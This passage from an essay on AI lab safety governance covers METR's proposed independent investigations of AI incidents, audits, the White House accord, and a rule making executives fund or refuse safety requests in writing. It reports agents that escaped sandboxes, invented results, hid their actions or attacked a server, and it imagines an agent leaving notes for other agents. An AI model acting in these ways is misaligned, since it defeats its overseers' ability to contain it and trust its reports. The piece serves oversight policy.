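METR has also proposed that companies record every serious incident of AI misbehaviour and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases across several companies, including agents that escaped sandboxes, invented results or hid what they had done.

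Investigators would establish what the agent did and which safeguards were active, then try to find which part of its training encouraged the behaviour. They would need to run the models themselves, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. They might also retrain a model without part of the data to see whether it still misbehaved. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, with a shorter one first to give the public the basic facts.

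The investigation at OpenAI in August was much smaller. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research worked at the company for a total of six days, according to METR's statement as reposted by beSpacific (2026). OpenAI's plans for fixing the problem were outside the investigation's scope. METR is now investigating Anthropic's incidents.

METR's questions are mostly about the model. The answers might explain why an agent attacked a server without revealing that two employees had asked for monitors and executives had refused. The Columbia board examined budgets, schedules and emails as well as the foam. Investigators who did the same after an AI incident would look at what staff had requested in the previous year and how managers had replied. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the company would publish its findings and the changes it makes, which could include changes to staffing.

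### Compulsory audits and the White House accord

Companies can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. On September 29, leading laboratories signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI presents its four agreements as part of keeping that pledge, so the accord may have had some effect. But the pledge sets no minimum for access or team size, and a narrow six-week project seems to satisfy it as well as a permanent office would.

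Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a shared standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. Shared rules would ease competitive pressure. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has complained that it must make costly safety choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

A law can make audits compulsory. SB 315, an Illinois bill that Anthropic backed, is the main state-level attempt. The Decoder reports that by June 2026 Amodei wanted more than the state bills he had supported. He called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, with a government agency able to block a dangerous model. He compared this to the way the US aviation regulator inspects aircraft.

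An agency's power to block a model's release would affect budgets more than an audit would. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety framework, but few of the promises in it concern staff or compute. If an agency could delay a release until monitoring improved, executives would have a strong reason to hire more engineers. The outside assessments that had begun at OpenAI and Anthropic by November were all voluntary.

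### Refusing a request in writing

The simplest arrangement would require laboratories to either fund a safety request or refuse it in writing. No laboratory is known to have adopted this rule, although OpenAI's dissent reports come close for training runs. Griffin's decision to launch Discovery is a useful precedent because he responded to the hazard his advisers had raised and took responsibility for launching.

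Suppose an engineer at a laboratory finds that the monitors cover only 31 of its 39 tests. The other eight are hacking tests of a new model and are due to start in ten days. The engineer asks for 300 chips and two colleagues for two weeks, which would delay the eight tests by five days. Under the rule, the executive in charge has three working days to grant the request, fund something smaller or refuse. If the executive doesn't answer by then, the tests can't start.

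The executive's first draft reads, "The sandbox is secure, and we need the results before the release." The second half is about the schedule and doesn't answer the hazard. The first half does, but the rule requires evidence, and it turns out that staff last tested the sandbox four months ago with a weaker model. The executive orders a new test, which takes two engineers three days and finds no way out. The final refusal reads:

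> I accept the risk that an agent could leave the sandbox and that nobody would notice until the next morning. Staff tested the sandbox this week with the current model and found no way out. The two engineers you asked for are repairing a flaw in our access controls until the 20th, when I will reconsider. This refusal ends immediately if an agent reaches the internet or contacts another agent.

The engineer may still disagree, but knows what the executive decided and why. The reply also goes to the on-call staff, the internal auditors and the board's safety committee. A week into the tests, an on-call engineer notices that an agent has left a note for other agents in a shared folder. The note looks harmless by itself, but the executive named that event in the refusal, so the on-call engineer has to stop the tests and the executive has to decide again with better evidence.

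The rule would have drawbacks. If staff sent 40 requests a month and each reply took two hours, executives would spend 80 hours a month writing, so the rule should apply only to requests above a certain size and let staff combine similar ones. Lawyers would also reasonably worry that a refusal could end up in court, as the Meta employees' messages did. Some executives might then approve whatever sounded most frightening, or ask staff over the phone not to file a request.

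Others would soon paste a standard paragraph into every refusal. Auditors could discourage that by choosing ten refusals each quarter and checking the reasons. In this case they would look at what the two engineers were doing until the 20th. If both were working on the launch, the directors would know that the executive had given them a false reason.
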